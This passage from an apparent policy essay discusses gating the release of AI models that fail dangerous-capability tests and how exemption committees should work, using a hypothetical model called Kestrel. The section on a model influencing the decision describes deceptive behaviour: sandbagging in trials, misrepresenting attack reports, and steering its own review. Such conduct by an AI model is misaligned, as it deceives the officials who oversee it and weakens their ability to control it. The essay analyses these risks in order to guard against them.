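This arrangement would be fairly safe against the danger that Kestrel failed on, because beginners couldn't use the model to attack anyone. But other dangers begin inside the company. A model can evade its developer's control before any release, and thieves can steal it from the developer's servers. Trahan's bill would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a developer's internal use for that reason, and Anthropic's framework would require developers to report on the risks of some models that they use only internally. Developers have to run a model to test and repair it, so a law that gated internal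 use would have to permit testing and define where it stops. Developers would have a strong reason to call most internal use testing.

If the gate covers internal use, it will also produce more exemption requests. Suppose ten developers each put six models a year through the gate and one in ten fails. Six models would then fail each year, which equals the total number of attempts to win a species exemption in the 47 years before 2026. If developers requested an exemption for every failed model and each hearing and report took 140 days, the committee's staff would have two or three cases under way at any time. Each agency or company that wanted to use a failed model for its own purpose could add another case.

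A permanent body with its own staff could handle six cases a year, but six department heads who have to attend in person could not. They would probably come to rely on their deputies and on standard conclusions, and exemptions would become routine. Consultation kept the species committee's caseload small by finding changes that let projects go ahead. An evaluator could do the same for AI releases by telling the developer which changes would let the model pass. For instance, Kestrel might pass if it stopped writing complete attack programs for unverified users, and the developer would then need no exemption.

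### When the model can influence the decision

Unlike an endangered fish, an AI model might help write the report about itself. The agency's analysts probably use AI to sort attack reports, estimate how many substations are at risk, summarize test records and draft the request. Some may use Kestrel or an earlier model from the same developer.

Research in 2025 and 2026 gives some reason to worry that a model could steer the committee's decision. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, and in experiments some have deceived their users or deliberately done poor work. Other studies have found that models can change people's minds in conversation. Many of the experiments were artificial, and there is no public evidence that a model has steered a government decision of this kind. But an exemption review would be a bad time to find out whether one can, because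 the officials are hurried, the evidence is secret, and the model under review may be the best available expert on the subject.

A misaligned Kestrel, meaning one with aims its developer didn't intend, could distort the evidence for an exemption without inventing an emergency. It could describe uncertain reports of attacks as confirmed, or leave the safer plan out of a list of options. It could also deliberately do badly in a trial on the agency's servers, so that 400 local copies looked necessary. Even without such aims, a model could distort the evidence if its training had taught it to please people and the people asking it wanted approval.

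Hiding an ability helps a model pass, so Kestrel's failure is fairly good evidence that it has the ability. The committee should be more suspicious of later evidence that the failure doesn't matter, because that evidence is easier to fake in Kestrel's favor.

Agreement among analysts also means less if they rely on the same model. Suppose three analysts review the request independently, and each has a 20 percent chance of missing a serious flaw. The chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If they all accept the same model's summary instead, and it has a 20 percent chance of omitting the flaw, the chance that all three miss it is 20 percent, which is 25 times as high. A committee's votes likewise mean less when its members follow one person's lead.

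Some precautions take little effort. The agency could bar Kestrel and closely related models from any part of the request, and require a person to check the number of attacks against the original reports. The committee could have people who don't work for the developer or the agency test the safer plan. It could also use an unrelated AI model to look for errors, although models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. These steps might take a day or two, so the agency would have time for them in a 45-day emergency but not in a six-hour one.

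Congress has begun to consider requiring reports of this kind of behavior. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in the Senate in June, would require military AI contractors to report tampering with a model's tests within 72 hours and material deceptive behavior within seven days. Seven days would be too late for Kestrel, because the committee votes by day 4 under the limited clause. An exemption law should require the developer to disclose any such incident before the vote.

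The bill would also require a senior official to confirm in writing that testing and legal review are complete before the military deploys AI for certain uses, including some cyber operations. The armed services committees would normally get 15 days' notice. In extraordinary circumstances the notice could come up to 48 hours after deployment. That exception delays the notice but still requires the tests, so it protects against a false sense of urgency better than a waiver of the tests would.

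### How hard an override should be to get

A slow, expensive procedure makes sense when a mistake would be permanent and waiting is cheap. Let *t* be the length of the procedure in days, *d* the cost to the public of each day's delay, *r* the amount by which the procedure lowers the chance of a harmful approval, and *H* the harm that such an approval would cause. The procedure is worth the wait if:

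*r* × *H* > *d* × *t*

Suppose a model that failed a biological weapons test would also speed up vaccine design, and withholding it costs the public $5 million a day. A 190-day procedure then costs $950 million. If the procedure lowers the chance of a harmful approval by five percentage points, it is worthwhile when the harm would exceed $19 billion. An engineered epidemic could easily do that much damage. In the Kestrel emergency, the delay might cost $100 million a day, which raises the threshold to $380 billion. A 30-day procedure that worked equally well would lower it to $60 billion.

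These figures are invented, and *r* is especially hard to know. The Tellico and Oregon decisions suggest that a demanding procedure can substantially affect the outcome, but *r* is close to zero if the members have already decided how to vote.

Other proposals would allow no override at all. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes a scoring system for AI products in which some failures block release regardless of the product's other scores, so that a good average can't hide "a non negotiable defect." The developer has to fix the problem, and nobody can argue that the benefits justify releasing the product anyway. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would similarly forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

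The advantage of a rule without exceptions over a committee is that developers will spend their money on fixing the model, and officials will have no exemption to sell or give to friends. For hazards on the scale of a pandemic, it is hard to think of a benefit that would justify giving everyone the ability to cause one. The usual objection, lost benefits, is a good one against a ban on a broad class of AI but a weaker one against a ban on releasing a particular model that has failed a particular test. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, raised it against the Sanders and Casar bill, which it called "a profound mistake" because advanced AI could speed up medical research and lower costs.

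The more serious problem is that officials may not obey an absolute rule in an emergency. If the power is failing and Kestrel would help, someone will find a way to use it, perhaps by calling the work a test or getting the evaluation changed. That would be an override with no expiry date and no record.

The case for a quick override depends on whom the delay hurts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), on the limits of national AI capability, notes that allied defenders need some of the same abilities that lead governments to restrict a model, such as finding software flaws. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the same problem for open releases, where withholding a model may mainly delay attackers who would have used it or defenders who can't get the same help elsewhere. The paper recommends tying any early access for defenders to concrete milestones, such as tested repairs. Kestrel's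 permission could therefore end once all 400 power companies had installed the repair, even before the 14 days were over.

This argument is good when the defenders are few and known, the agency can switch the model off, and attackers don't already have something equally capable. It supports running Kestrel on the agency's servers from day 1. It gives much less support to the 400 copies the agency originally asked for, because a single leak would give attackers the same tool, and they would keep it after the emergency.
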